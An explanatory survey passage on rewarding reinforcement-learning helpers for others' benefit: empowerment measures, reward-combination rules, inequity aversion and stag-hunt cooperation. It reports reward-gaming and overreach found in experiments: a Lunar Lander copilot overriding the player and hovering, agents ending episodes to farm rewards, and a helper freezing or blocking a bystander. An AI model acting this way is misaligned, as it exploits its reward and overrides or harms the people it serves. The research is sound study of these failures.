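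Across their environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that helpers rewarded for choice could perform comparably to agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better.

### Counting only what the recipient controls

An older measure, *empowerment*, tries to count only the outcomes that the recipient's own actions decide. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for Assistance via Empowerment), made it a reward for helping. The empowerment of a state $s$ over $T$ steps is

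$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)}\; \big[ H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A, s) \big]$$

where $A$ is a sequence of $T$ actions and $S_T$ is the state it leads to. The first entropy measures how varied the outcomes are. The second measures how uncertain the outcome remains once the actions are known, and subtracting it removes the variety that comes from luck. The maximum is over all the ways the recipient could choose its actions.

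Suppose the parcel robot has two buttons in front of it. Each button opens one of its own two chutes at random, and the four chutes lead to four different rooms. Pressing a random button leads to each room with probability 1/4, so entropic choice is 2 bits. But the robot controls only which pair of rooms is possible, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If each button led to one fixed room, both measures would be 1 bit.

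Taking the maximum also means that a recipient's empowerment doesn't fall when it strongly prefers one option. A parcel robot with four usable doors has an empowerment of 2 bits even if it picks the same one 97% of the time, because the measure depends on what it could do. Another advantage is that unusable or redundant options don't increase empowerment. In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot controls four doors around a person. One door is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place, so opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening two usable doors that lead to different places.

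The dead end remains a problem, because a hallway leaves few outcomes under anyone's control within a few steps. Empowerment also takes a lot of computation, since five actions and a horizon of ten steps give almost 10 million action sequences. An exact algorithm works in small environments where the helper knows all the transition probabilities, but it does not scale to long horizons or many states. Du and colleagues wanted a copilot that could learn while a person was playing, so they replaced empowerment with a proxy that is faster to compute. The training code simulates a handful of random action sequences and measures how widely the final states vary. This omits the second entropy, so a high score can reflect noise rather than control when some states are noisier than others.

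### Empowerment against guessing the goal

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference, in which the helper estimates the recipient's goal from its movements. A simulated person tries to reach a goal square but is hemmed in by blocks that only the helper can move. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

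| Helper | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Proxy for empowerment | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
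| Helper that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference failed when the helper put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no new information, so both stayed stuck. The empowerment helper avoided this because a block next to the person reduces their options. But it also cleared paths the person didn't need, so the person took longer to reach the goal. Goal inference worked better when the list of possible goals was short and correct.

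The method was less dependable elsewhere. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' gridworlds, it opened the door only with a horizon of 3, and at horizons of 3 and 12 it blocked the way to the apple in the dead end. Myers and colleagues repeated the block experiment with more blocks. The method did well with two blocks, but on the harder versions it did worse than a helper that moved at random.

### Adding empowerment to a task reward

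Du and colleagues also added the recipient's empowerment, multiplied by a weight $b$, to a task reward. They tested this in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot can override the player's controls. It sees the lander's motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not where the flags are. Its task reward depends on landing at the right site, and its altruistic term is the empowerment proxy, computed from ten random simulations of the lander's future.

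Du and colleagues describe Lunar Lander as giving a reward at the end of the game, positive for a landing and negative for a crash, a timeout or flying off the screen. That would make the reward sparse, although the standard version also rewards progress toward the landing site.

The copilots first trained for 500 episodes with simulated pilots that each had a different flaw. The figures are the percentages of successful landings with the best copilot, averaged over ten runs.

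| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Task reward only | Task reward and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Often repeats its last action | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Often takes a wrong action | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never fires the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

Twenty people then played 50 episodes with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully 17% of the time when the copilot had only the task reward, and 33% when it also had the altruistic reward. The second copilot slowed and steadied the lander, which gave people time to steer. They agreed more strongly that this copilot made parts of the task easier. They also reported more control over the lander, but that difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions.

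So a choice-based term can improve results on the task itself. But this case was unusually favourable, because the copilot's task was to help the player land. The two also shared one lander, so the term rewarded keeping it controllable for whoever was flying, which might have helped even a purely selfish copilot.

The gain also depended on the weight $b$. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10, and 0.001 worked best. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing would have left the lander with nowhere else to go. This is the dead-end failure again, but in Lunar Lander a longer horizon would not help, because landing ends the game.

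### Empowerment at larger scale

Myers and colleagues developed *effective empowerment*, a version of empowerment that a neural network can learn from experience. It drops the maximum and measures how much the recipient's actual action helps predict its future states. The training code trains two models to predict where the recipient will end up, one with the recipient's current action and one without it. The helper's reward is high when the first prediction is much better than the second.

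They tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The recipient was a program trained to imitate human players, and the helper received no reward for finished dishes. In a cramped kitchen, the pair averaged 91 with this helper, 69 with a random one, 39 with one that inferred the recipient's reward, and 5 with one using Du and colleagues' method. The new helper also scored highest in two other kitchens, by smaller margins.

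Using the recipient's actual behaviour makes the measure easier to learn and directs help toward the states the recipient tends to seek, but it also brings back the problem of the determined recipient. The information an action carries about the future cannot exceed the action's entropy, so a recipient that takes one action 97% of the time has at most about 0.24 bits of effective empowerment at that step, however many future states it could reach.

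Myers and colleagues also give the instrumental-convergence argument a mathematical form. If $\mathcal{J}$ is the recipient's expected return, averaged over many possible reward functions, they prove that

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\beta$ describes how reliably the recipient picks better actions over worse ones. High empowerment guarantees a certain average return. The proof requires that the horizon is long enough, that every state is reachable, and that reward functions are spread uniformly over all the states. Real goals are not spread uniformly. A parcel robot's goals, for example, are all deliveries, and most arrangements of the building matter only if they affect a delivery. The theorem also guarantees nothing for any single goal, so it is consistent with the example of the couple and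 their child.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) studies a language model that helps a programmer by suggesting code. When a programmer writes boilerplate, their next words are easy to predict and their choices have little effect. The assistant is meant to write the predictable part and stop at the next real decision.

To train the assistant, Ellis and colleagues cut off human-written code at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of each following token (a word or fragment of a word). The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.25 and successive probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the combined probability is 0.68 after three tokens and 0.21 after four, so the assistant learns to write only three tokens.

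In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% less of what they had accepted. It also raised a simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over an assistant trained by ordinary fine-tuning. These are the most practical results for the idea so far, but they are only indirectly relevant to reward design because Ellis and colleagues used empowerment to choose the training examples and did not add it to a task reward.

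### When options for one person cost another

All of these helpers served a single recipient. Yang and colleagues added a bystander, whom the helper's reward ignores. In their five-by-five gridworlds, a user and a bystander each walk to goals that reappear elsewhere once reached, and the helper moves boxes. They trained one helper to maximise the user's effective empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They measured whether the bystander had less empowerment than with a helper acting at random. The table gives the share of layouts where this happened, out of 100 for each kind of helper.

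| What the helper can do | Empowers the user | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of these helpers had a reason to harm the bystander. One helper, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed them toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the user's goal never appeared in that corner. The helper left the box in place because moving it did not help the user. A random helper would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so "disempowerment" here includes failing to help.

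The helper that empowered the user did less damage when it had the extra ability to move any box, perhaps because it could then help in more ways that didn't affect the bystander. The two helpers differed sharply when they could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring helper treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal and froze it to stop them. The empowering helper assumed that the bystander moved at random when it estimated the user's empowerment, so its estimate already allowed for those movements.

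The obvious remedy is to reward the helper for both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried an equally weighted sum in 110 layouts. The original helper had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less under the new reward.

An equal sum also doesn't care how the options are distributed. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a total that favours whoever has fewest. They begin by replacing empowerment, which they criticise for having no clear connection to achieving goals. Their measure of a person's power is

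$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,2}$$

where $C_g$ is the probability that the person would achieve goal $g$ if they had it, discounted for delay. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options over gambles. With the two random buttons, the parcel robot has a 50% chance of reaching any of the four rooms it might want, so if those rooms are the only goals and delay is ignored, its power is 0 bits. If each button led to one fixed room, its power would be 1 bit.

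They then combine several people's power as

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $\xi$ sets how strongly the total favours the least powerful. Take $\xi = 1$, a user with 3 bits and a bystander with 1. The total is 0.68. If the helper moves one bit from the bystander to the user, the sum of their power is still 4 bits, but the total falls to −0.09. If it moves one bit the other way, the total rises to 1.

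Heitzig and Potham derive most of this formula from stated principles, for example that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should count as an improvement. They analyse how a robot would behave in simple situations and leave large-scale experiments to a companion paper. Their robot has no task of its own and does not need to know what anyone wants, but it does need a list of possible goals and a model of how each person would act if they had each one.

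## How are the altruistic reward and the task reward combined?

Most learning algorithms maximise a single number, so the training code has to combine the task reward with the estimate of the recipient's benefit, whether that estimate comes from projection, inference or a count of options. The rule for combining them determines how much of its own task the helper will give up for the recipient, and affects whether the helper learns the task at all.

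### Adding and averaging

The simplest rule is the weighted sum from the earlier examples, with a weight $b$:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + b\, r_{\text{alt}}$$

A weighted average uses a share $w$ instead:

$$r = (1-w)\, r_{\text{task}} + w\, r_{\text{alt}}$$

The two rules have the same optimal policies when $b = w/(1-w)$, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. A weight of $b = 0.5$ corresponds to a share of $w = 1/3$, and a weight of $b = 1$ to a share of $w = 1/2$. Only the average allows a completely selfless helper, with $w = 1$. Training can still differ between the two rules, because adding a term makes the total reward larger, which makes the updates larger.

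Even a small weight $b$ can change what the helper does. In the earlier example, stopping to hold a door lowers the helper's task return from 0.91 to 0.87. If this lets the parcel robot receive a reward of 1 for a delivery on the tenth step, stopping is the better policy once $b$ exceeds about 0.05.

Researchers write this trade-off in several ways. *Social value orientation*, a measure from social psychology, gives the agent $\cos\phi$ times its own reward plus $\sin\phi$ times the average reward of the others, so $b = \tan\phi$. The agent is selfish when the angle $\phi$ is 0°, weighs both equally at 45° and is selfless at 90°. In *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test games, each agent keeps a proportion of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others. If five agents each keep a third, another agent's reward counts half as much to an agent as its own. *Dota 2 with Large Scale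 Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, which gives each player a mixture of its own reward and the mean reward of its five-player team. At the maximum "team spirit" of 1, each player receives only the team mean, which includes its own reward, so $w = 0.8$.

A weighted average can also promote cooperation without any altruistic term. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) takes a weighted average of an agent's payoff and the payoff it would get against a copy of itself. In one of the paper's games, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other agent does, but an agent and its copy each earn 2 more if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperating therefore becomes the better choice once the payoff against the copy has more than a third of the weight.

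### A rare large reward and a frequent small one

Suppose the helper can earn an altruistic reward of 0.02 at every step by opening doors near the hall, and the episode ends when it enters the distant room. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying near the hall forever gives a return of $0.02/(1-0.99) = 2$. Going to the room gives at most about 1.1, even if the helper earns the altruistic reward all the way there. The best policy is therefore never to do the task, even though the task reward is fifty times as large as a single altruistic reward.

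It therefore makes more sense to compare returns than single rewards. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) combines a novelty bonus with a task reward of 0 or 1. Its training code estimates the return from the bonus with the same formula, $r/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplies the task reward by three times that estimate, which would make the distant room worth 6. The paper scales the task reward this way because both reward streams train a largely shared network, and the larger stream would otherwise have a higher effective learning rate.

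Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, instead divide their novelty bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns. This keeps the bonus on a consistent scale across games and throughout training. Applied to an altruistic term, it would also change how much the recipient's benefit counts relative to the task reward. If the standard deviation of the altruistic returns fell to a quarter of its early value, the same benefit to the recipient would count four times as much.

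Running totals have a less obvious effect on scale. Agents often earn rewards at different times, so researchers who compare agents' rewards tend to use a running total that decays over time. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, for example, each agent's total keeps 97.5% of its value from one step to the next. A single reward of 1 therefore counts again, in shrinking amounts, at every later step, and these amounts can add up to as much as 40 across all steps. A weight that works for a running total can be far too small for a single-step reward.

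In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how to scale rewards when a language model is trained on several at once, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short answer. A common method samples a group of answers, adds up the rewards for each, and rescales the totals to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a group of two where one answer earns nothing, the other gets the same rescaled score whether it earned one reward or both. Liu and colleagues rescale the rewards separately before adding them, which preserves the difference.

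Rescaling each reward separately also gives rare successes more weight. By their formula, if one attempt in sixteen earns the task reward, its rescaled task reward is 3.75. If half the attempts earn the altruistic reward, the rescaled altruistic reward for each of them is only 0.97. But when no attempt succeeds at the task, the altruistic reward alone determines the update.

Liu and colleagues also found that weights often failed when one reward was much easier to earn than another. The model tended to pursue the easy reward even when that reward had a lower weight. It worked better to give the easy reward only when the hard one had reached a threshold. Under this rule, the helper would earn the reward for opening doors only in episodes where it reached the distant room. That would give the task priority, but the altruistic reward could not help with exploration, because the helper would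 not receive it until it had found the room.

### Separate value estimates

The training code can also learn a separate value for each reward and mix the values:

$$Q(s,a) = Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) + b\, Q_{\text{alt}}(s,a)$$

In principle, this is the same as adding the rewards, because a return is a sum. The practical advantage is that each network can adapt to the size and variability of its own reward. (Empathic DQN also mixes learned values, but it computes both from a single selfish network.)

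Both estimates have to describe the same policy. Suppose a corridor leads to a junction where the helper can turn left for a task reward of 1 or right for an altruistic reward of 1, but not both. If each network estimates the value of the best turn for its own reward, the estimates add up to 2 at $b = 1$, although the helper can only get 1. The helper would then wrongly prefer this corridor to one that leads to 0.75 of each reward. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) avoids this error by training both networks to evaluate the policy that maximises the weighted sum.

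Their intrinsic reward was for novelty. They tested the two networks in an empty room where picking up a coin earned 1 and ended the episode. The task reward favours going straight to the coin, while the novelty bonus favours visiting every other square first. Their system learned a family of policies with different weights on novelty, including zero. When a single network had to represent all the values, even the zero-weight policy had trouble learning the task as the largest novelty weight increased. Separate networks made learning much more robust. On ten difficult Atari games, removing the separate networks lowered the full system's performance by more than 20%.

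Other results are mixed. *RLeXplore* (2024) reports that using two value functions worked better than adding the rewards together in Procgen-Maze, a maze game with sparse rewards. Burda and colleagues expected the same in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, but a single value function did slightly better when both rewards ended with the episode. Their two value functions shared most of a network and their bonus was already rescaled, so there may have been less to gain from separating the rewards.

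Burda and colleagues kept separate estimates so that each stream could have its own discount factor and end point. They let the novelty return continue past the end of the game, and the agent explored more rooms. The same choice would suit a helper whose open doors remain useful to the parcel robot after the helper has finished. But Burda and colleagues point out that if a task return continues in this way, an agent can collect a reward near the start, end the episode on purpose and repeat. An altruistic reward, unlike a novelty reward, need not fade with repetition, so the helper could do the same with a door near the hall.

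Many algorithms update the policy using *advantages*, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected. *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li et al., 2021) uses advantages to train simulated cars. One value network predicts a car's own return and another predicts the average return of nearby cars. The training code computes an advantage from each network and combines the two with weights $\cos\phi$ and $\sin\phi$.

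Mohamed and colleagues compared adding a social term to the reward with adding it to the advantages, after standardising each agent's advantages. Errors in estimating another agent's reward distort both the policy and the value network if the term is in the reward, but only the policy if it is in the advantages. A purely benevolent term worked better in the advantages, while a term that penalised inequality worked better in the reward if it also included an estimate of future returns.

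### Penalising inequality

A helper that maximises a sum or an average doesn't care who gets the reward. *Inequity aversion*, which Edward Hughes and colleagues adapted from economics, changes this by subtracting a penalty for every difference between an agent's running total $e_i$ and the totals of the other $N-1$ agents:

$$r_i - \frac{c_{\text{behind}}}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0) - \frac{c_{\text{ahead}}}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0)$$

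This rule does not reward an agent simply for making others better off. An agent that is behind can even gain by lowering another agent's total.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine concern for others with concern for equality. Their rule, Altruistic and Fairness Preference (AFP), is a weighted power mean. For two agents with returns $R_{\text{own}}$ and $R_{\text{other}}$, it is

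$$u = \big[(1-w)\,R_{\text{own}}^{\,\rho} + w\,R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\big]^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter $\rho$ sets how strongly inequality lowers the result. At $\rho = 1$ the formula is the ordinary weighted average, and at $\rho = -1$ it is the harmonic mean. As $\rho$ falls further, the result approaches the smaller of the two returns. (Wei and colleagues describe $\rho = 0$ as indifferent to inequality, but in their formula this is true of $\rho = 1$.) Power means generally don't work with negative numbers, so the training code calculates gains and losses separately and subtracts one from the other.

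With equal shares ($w = 0.5$), if the helper gets 1 and the recipient gets 4, the plain average is 2.5 and the harmonic mean is 1.6. If the helper gets 0 and the recipient gets 4, the average is 2 but the harmonic mean is 0. A sparse task reward is 0 at almost every step, so a harmonic mean applied step by step would give the helper no guidance at those steps, however much it helped. With values of $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the signal is weaker than with the plain average but not zero.

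This is one reason to apply the rule to returns, as Wei and colleagues do. Suppose the parcel robot makes its delivery on the third step and the helper reaches its room on the tenth. At every step, at least one of them gets 0, so the harmonic mean of their rewards is always 0. Their returns are 0.98 and 0.91, with a harmonic mean of 0.95. But returns don't help before the helper's first success, because its return is then also 0.

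Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Cleanup and Harvest, versions of the river-cleaning and apple-picking games described earlier. In Cleanup, they made half of the cleaning attempts fail. Rewards are frequent in both games once apples are growing. AFP used $w = 0.7$ in both, with $\rho = 0.2$ in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest. In the table, equality is 0 when one agent gets everything and 1 when both get the same.

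| Reward rule | Cleanup: total reward per step | Cleanup: equality | Cleanup: runs where both agents cleaned | Harvest: total reward per step | Harvest: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Plain average | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| AFP | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

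With the plain average, one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate almost all the apples. That pair cleaned almost as much as the AFP pair but got far fewer apples. When cleaning always worked, both AFP agents cleaned in only 6 of 10 runs.

AFP differed from the plain average in both $w$ and $\rho$, so the table alone can't show which one mattered. Other tests in Cleanup varied them separately. A higher $w$ made agents clean more, but equality collapsed when $w$ was very high. A lower $\rho$ hardly changed the total amount of cleaning but divided the work and the apples more evenly. The Harvest comparison is weaker evidence because it used a single random seed. In Harvest, the selfish agents were the most equal because both had stripped the same orchard. Wei and colleagues also note that rewards unrelated to an agent's own actions add noise and slow its learning.

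### Fixed, changing and learned weights

Designers usually fix the weight in advance, often after trying several values. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) instead derives the weight from human choices. Participants chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for themselves and a partner. The difference between their choices in the two cases set the weight for agents in a matching game. The trained agents chose the safe option 45.9% of the time when a partner was involved, close to the human rate of 48.4%. The agents were tested on the same kind of choice used to set the weight, so the result doesn't show that the weight would suit another task.

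The altruistic term can be phased out by decaying its weight during training. For example, the weight in episode $k$ could be $b_k = b_0(1 - k/K)$, which reaches zero after $K$ episodes. If the helper keeps separate value estimates for the two rewards, $b$ can change without retraining a network on differently scaled rewards. But both estimates still describe the old policy and need time to adjust.

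OpenAI did the opposite in Dota 2 and raised team spirit to 1 during training, because the team's success was the real objective. Early in training, a player that shares its teammates' rewards has trouble telling which of its own actions were good. In a small test, players with a team spirit of 0 learned fastest at the very start, before those with 0.3 and 0.5 overtook them. However, each player had its own dense reward for things like gaining gold. A helper with a sparse reward lacks this signal, so it might benefit from a high altruistic weight early in training.

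Badia and colleagues chose the weight based on task performance. Their system had 32 combinations of novelty weight and discount factor. Before each episode, a selection algorithm picked one, favouring those that had recently earned the highest task return but sometimes trying others. In several games, it moved from more exploratory policies to less exploratory ones as training went on, without a preset schedule. But this method can't compare weights until at least one has led to a success.

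Peng and colleagues learned the angle $\phi$ by estimating how a small change in it would alter the next policy update, and whether the new policy would raise the average reward of all the cars. At a simulated intersection, 79% of cars reached their destination, compared with 60% when each car learned from its own reward alone. In four other road layouts, the gain was 3 to 7 percentage points. When cars learned only from their neighbours' rewards, 6% succeeded in the car park. When they learned only from the average reward of all cars, none succeeded in any layout, since one car's actions barely affected that average. Peng and colleagues also tried drawing $\phi$ from a narrow range around zero instead of learning it. That setting was almost selfish, so the experiment doesn't show that learning $\phi$ is better than choosing a good fixed value.

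### Evolving the altruistic term

Jane Wang, Edward Hughes and colleagues used evolution to find the altruistic term itself. They trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent had a policy network, which learned by reinforcement learning, and a small reward network, which computed the intrinsic reward. The reward network passed one number for each of the five players through two hidden units. Its 14 weights stayed fixed during reinforcement learning. Each agent estimated the value of the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards separately.

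Evolution copied the more successful networks and made small random changes to them. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of measuring success and forming groups:

- **Individual selection, random groups:** Each agent had its own reward network, and success meant a high return for that agent. This did no better in Cleanup than having no reward network, and only moderately better in Harvest. The reward networks tended to evolve to be selfish.
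- **Individual selection, sorted groups:** Agents that had recently cooperated played with other cooperators. This produced high returns, but only when the agents also had reward networks.
- **Group selection, random groups:** All five players used the same reward network, which came from a separate population, and its success was the group's total return. The policy networks still competed on individual return. This did as well as sorting the agents, and as well as the hand-designed inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues.

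Without any reward network, agents in random groups ended up earning nothing in Cleanup. An episode began with no apples, so the task reward was effectively sparse until an agent cleaned the river. The altruistic term gave no extra feedback at that stage, because it could reward a cleaner only after another agent had eaten an apple.

Wang and colleagues also found that running totals of recent rewards worked better as inputs than predictions of future rewards, probably because the predictions were useless until the agents had learned good value estimates. In Cleanup, evolution produced a simple rule that rewarded an agent when others were rewarded. In Harvest, two parts of the network had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to discourage one another from taking too many apples. All the agents knew one another's rewards exactly.

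### Which rule for which purpose

If the altruistic term is only a training aid, a fixed weight is a poor choice because the term stays in the objective after it is no longer useful. Decaying the weight to zero removes the term. Selecting weights by task return also removes it, once a weight of zero gives the best results. Ignoring $Q_{\text{alt}}$ after training is less reliable, because $Q_{\text{task}}$ was learned for a helper that pursued both rewards. Badia and colleagues avoid this problem by including a policy with zero novelty weight in training. A later section covers rules that preserve the task's optimal policy throughout.

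If the recipient's benefit is part of the goal, a fixed $b$ or $w$ is useful because it sets how much task reward the designer would give up for that benefit, provided both rewards keep a constant scale. A learned weight depends on the criterion used to select it. Wang and colleagues got random groups to cooperate by selecting for the group's return, whereas selecting for each agent's own return mostly produced selfish reward networks.

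An inequality-averse mean suits a designer who cares how benefits are divided, but it can make the reward for helping depend on the helper's own success. With a harmonic mean, a helper that never reaches its room gets no reward for opening a door for the parcel robot.

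## Does caring about others help an agent find a sparse reward?

An altruistic term can help an agent with a sparse task reward in three ways. It can give the agent more frequent feedback. It can draw the agent to states that matter to several agents, which may include the ones its own task depends on. When several agents learn together, it can lead them to settle on a joint behaviour that gives each of them more reward. These effects are separate, so evidence for one does not support the others.

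A helper in the ten-door building might earn an altruistic reward for unblocking a delivery point five doors in. If it picked doors at random, it would first get there after about 1,400 steps on average, compared with 1.4 million for the distant room. Once it had learned the way there and picked doors at random only beyond that point, it would need about 6,500 more steps to find the distant room. Rewards for deliveries to the cupboard off the hall would also be frequent, but they would not shorten the search. Frequent feedback shortens the search only when it comes from somewhere on the way to the goal, or teaches the helper something it will need there. The tag experiment does not test this, because its helpers had no task of their own.

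### The stag hunt

Some rewards are hard to get because two agents have to take the same risk at the same time. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) study a game in which two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging. The table gives one player's payoffs.

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
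| Agent hunts | $h = 2$ | $g = -2$ |
| Agent forages | $c = 1$ | $m = 1$ |

The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both players hunt and one where both forage. In either case, neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. Hunting together gives twice the reward, but foraging is safe. If an agent doubts that its partner will hunt, it forages. This gives the partner a reason to doubt it too, and the pair can easily end up foraging permanently.

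An altruistic agent gives a share $w$ to its partner's payoff and $1-w$ to its own. If it expects its partner to hunt with probability $p$, it prefers hunting when

$$p\,h + (1-p)\big[(1-w)g + wc\big] \;\ge\; p\big[(1-w)c + wg\big] + (1-p)\,m$$

The left side is the value of hunting and the right side is the value of foraging. Solving for $p$ gives the lowest probability at which hunting is worthwhile:

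$$p^* = \frac{(m-g) - w(c-g)}{h+m-g-c}$$

With the payoffs above, a selfish agent hunts only if it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is at least $3/4 = 0.75$. An agent that weighs both payoffs equally ($w = 0.5$) needs a probability of only $1.5/4 = 0.375$. This agent needs less confidence because it no longer sees foraging as safe. If it forages while its partner hunts, it earns 1 but its partner loses 2, so it values that outcome at −0.5.

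Peysakhovich and Lerer assume that each agent starts with some belief about its partner, chooses the best reply, and becomes more confident whenever it sees its partner hunt. If both agents start above their thresholds, they hunt, grow more confident and keep hunting. The starting points that lead to an equilibrium are called its basin of attraction. If each starting belief is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the thresholds give these chances:

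| Pair | Both start above their thresholds and hunt | Both start below and forage | One above, one below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One selfish, one with $w = 0.5$ | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Two with $w = 0.5$ | 39% | 14% | 47% |

In the last column, the outcome depends on which agent changes its mind first.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either agent's $w$ enlarges the basin for hunting in any two-choice game where $h > c \ge m > g$. They also prove that once one agent's $w$ reaches $(m-g)/(c-g)$, hunting is at least as good as foraging for that agent whatever its partner does, and the pair converges on hunting. In the game above, this threshold is 1, so an agent that weighs both payoffs equally makes hunting more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If the payoff for foraging while the partner hunts were 1.5, a $w$ of 0.86 would be enough. The result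 also holds for symmetric games with more choices, as long as every pair of choices forms a stag hunt.

The altruist's own task return can rise too, because each agent earns 2 per round instead of 1 once both hunt. So a designer who cares only about their own agent's return can have a reason to make it altruistic. The designer could later remove the altruistic term without giving either agent a reason to stop hunting, because hunting is a selfish agent's best reply to a partner that hunts.

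### From two players to Atari

The theorem applies to agents that reason about beliefs, but Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained agents by policy gradient, which raises the probability of actions that led to high reward. They compared selfish agents ($w = 0$) with altruistic ones ($w = 0.5$) and varied the payoff for hunting alone. Selfish pairs often ended up foraging, especially when that payoff was very low. Having one altruist in the pair helped almost as much as having two, but neither always led to hunting.

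*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses the same payoffs and calls the game low, medium or high risk when hunting alone pays −2, −6 or −10. For these three levels, the formula gives selfish thresholds of 0.75, 0.88 and 0.92, and equal-weight thresholds of 0.375, 0.44 and 0.46. The equal-weight threshold stays below 0.5 however low the lone hunter's payoff gets.

With five players, the effect depended on who was connected to whom. Each player made one choice per round and used it in a stag hunt with every neighbour. In a star network, where four players are connected only to a fifth in the middle, making the middle player altruistic greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted. When every player was connected to every other, a single altruist had little effect.

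Altruism also failed in the weak-link game, where five players each choose an effort $e_i$ from 0 to 5 and player $i$ earns $A \min_j(e_j) - e_i$. The lowest effort therefore limits what everyone can earn. Coordination stayed poor even when all five players were altruistic and the multiplier $A$ was high. This may be because, under this payoff formula, a player already above the minimum can't help the others by working harder, and when two players tie for the lowest effort, neither can raise the minimum alone.

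Peysakhovich and Lerer then tried four two-player games in which agents learned from images and had to carry out a whole sequence of moves:

- **Markov Stag Hunt:** On a five-by-five grid, picking a plant earns 1. Catching the stag together earns each agent 5, but meeting it alone costs points. The stag moves toward the nearest agent.
- **Harvest:** Picking a young plant earns 1 for the picker, while waiting until it matures earns 2 for both agents. (This is not the apple game of the same name.)
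- **Escalation:** Two agents earn 1 each whenever they step on a lit square together, after which a neighbouring square lights up. If one leaves, the other pays a penalty that grows with the length of the streak.
- **Escalation Pong:** In this version of the Atari game, both players earn 1 for each hit. If one misses, the other pays a penalty that grows with the length of the rally.

They trained agents for 200,000 episodes in the first two games, 500,000 in Escalation and 380,000 in Pong. They measured one agent's return when neither agent was altruistic, when only that agent was, and when both were. Altruism generally raised that agent's return, though the effect was weakest in Markov Stag Hunt and in Harvest at very high risk. A single altruist helped in Harvest, where an agent acting at random often comes across a mature plant and one patient agent makes it easy for the other to learn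 patience. A single altruist helped little in Markov Stag Hunt, where the stag chases the nearest agent. Early in training, that agent usually meets the stag alone and learns to stay away.

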